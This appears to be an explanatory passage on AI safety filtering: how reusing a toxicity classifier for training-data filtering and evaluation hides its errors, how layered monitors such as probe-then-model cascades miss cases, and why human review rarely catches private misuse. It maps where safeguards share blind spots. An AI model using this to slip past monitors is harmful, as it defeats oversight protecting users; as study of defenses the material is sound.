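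Using the same classifier to filter a language model's training data and to evaluate the model can hide the classifier's errors. Some developers filtered training data with Perspective, and researchers then used Perspective to evaluate language models. If Perspective gives sarcastic abuse low toxicity scores, the abuse stays in the training data and the model learns to produce it. Perspective then gives the model's sarcastic abuse low scores too, so the model seems less toxic than it is. Perspective makes the opposite error with African-American English, which it flags too often. Filtering therefore removes much of it from the training data, and a low toxicity score afterwards doesn't reveal the loss.

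Layers are more likely to help when they use different information, as in the PAN system, where one part assessed the query and another searched the trace for a refusal. Their order also matters because, in a two-stage system like the one for Gemini, the probe's confident errors never reach the language model unless the model also receives a small random share of the low-scoring prompts.

Human review is the layer least likely to share the filters' blind spots, provided that reviewers also read texts that every filter passed. But with misuse at 1 in 10,000 prompts, a random sample of 10,000 would contain about one attempt on average, and fewer after filtering. Social media platforms can supplement such samples with reports from users who see abuse. In a private conversation with a language model, no other user sees the exchange, and a person seeking dangerous help has no reason to report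 a successful answer.
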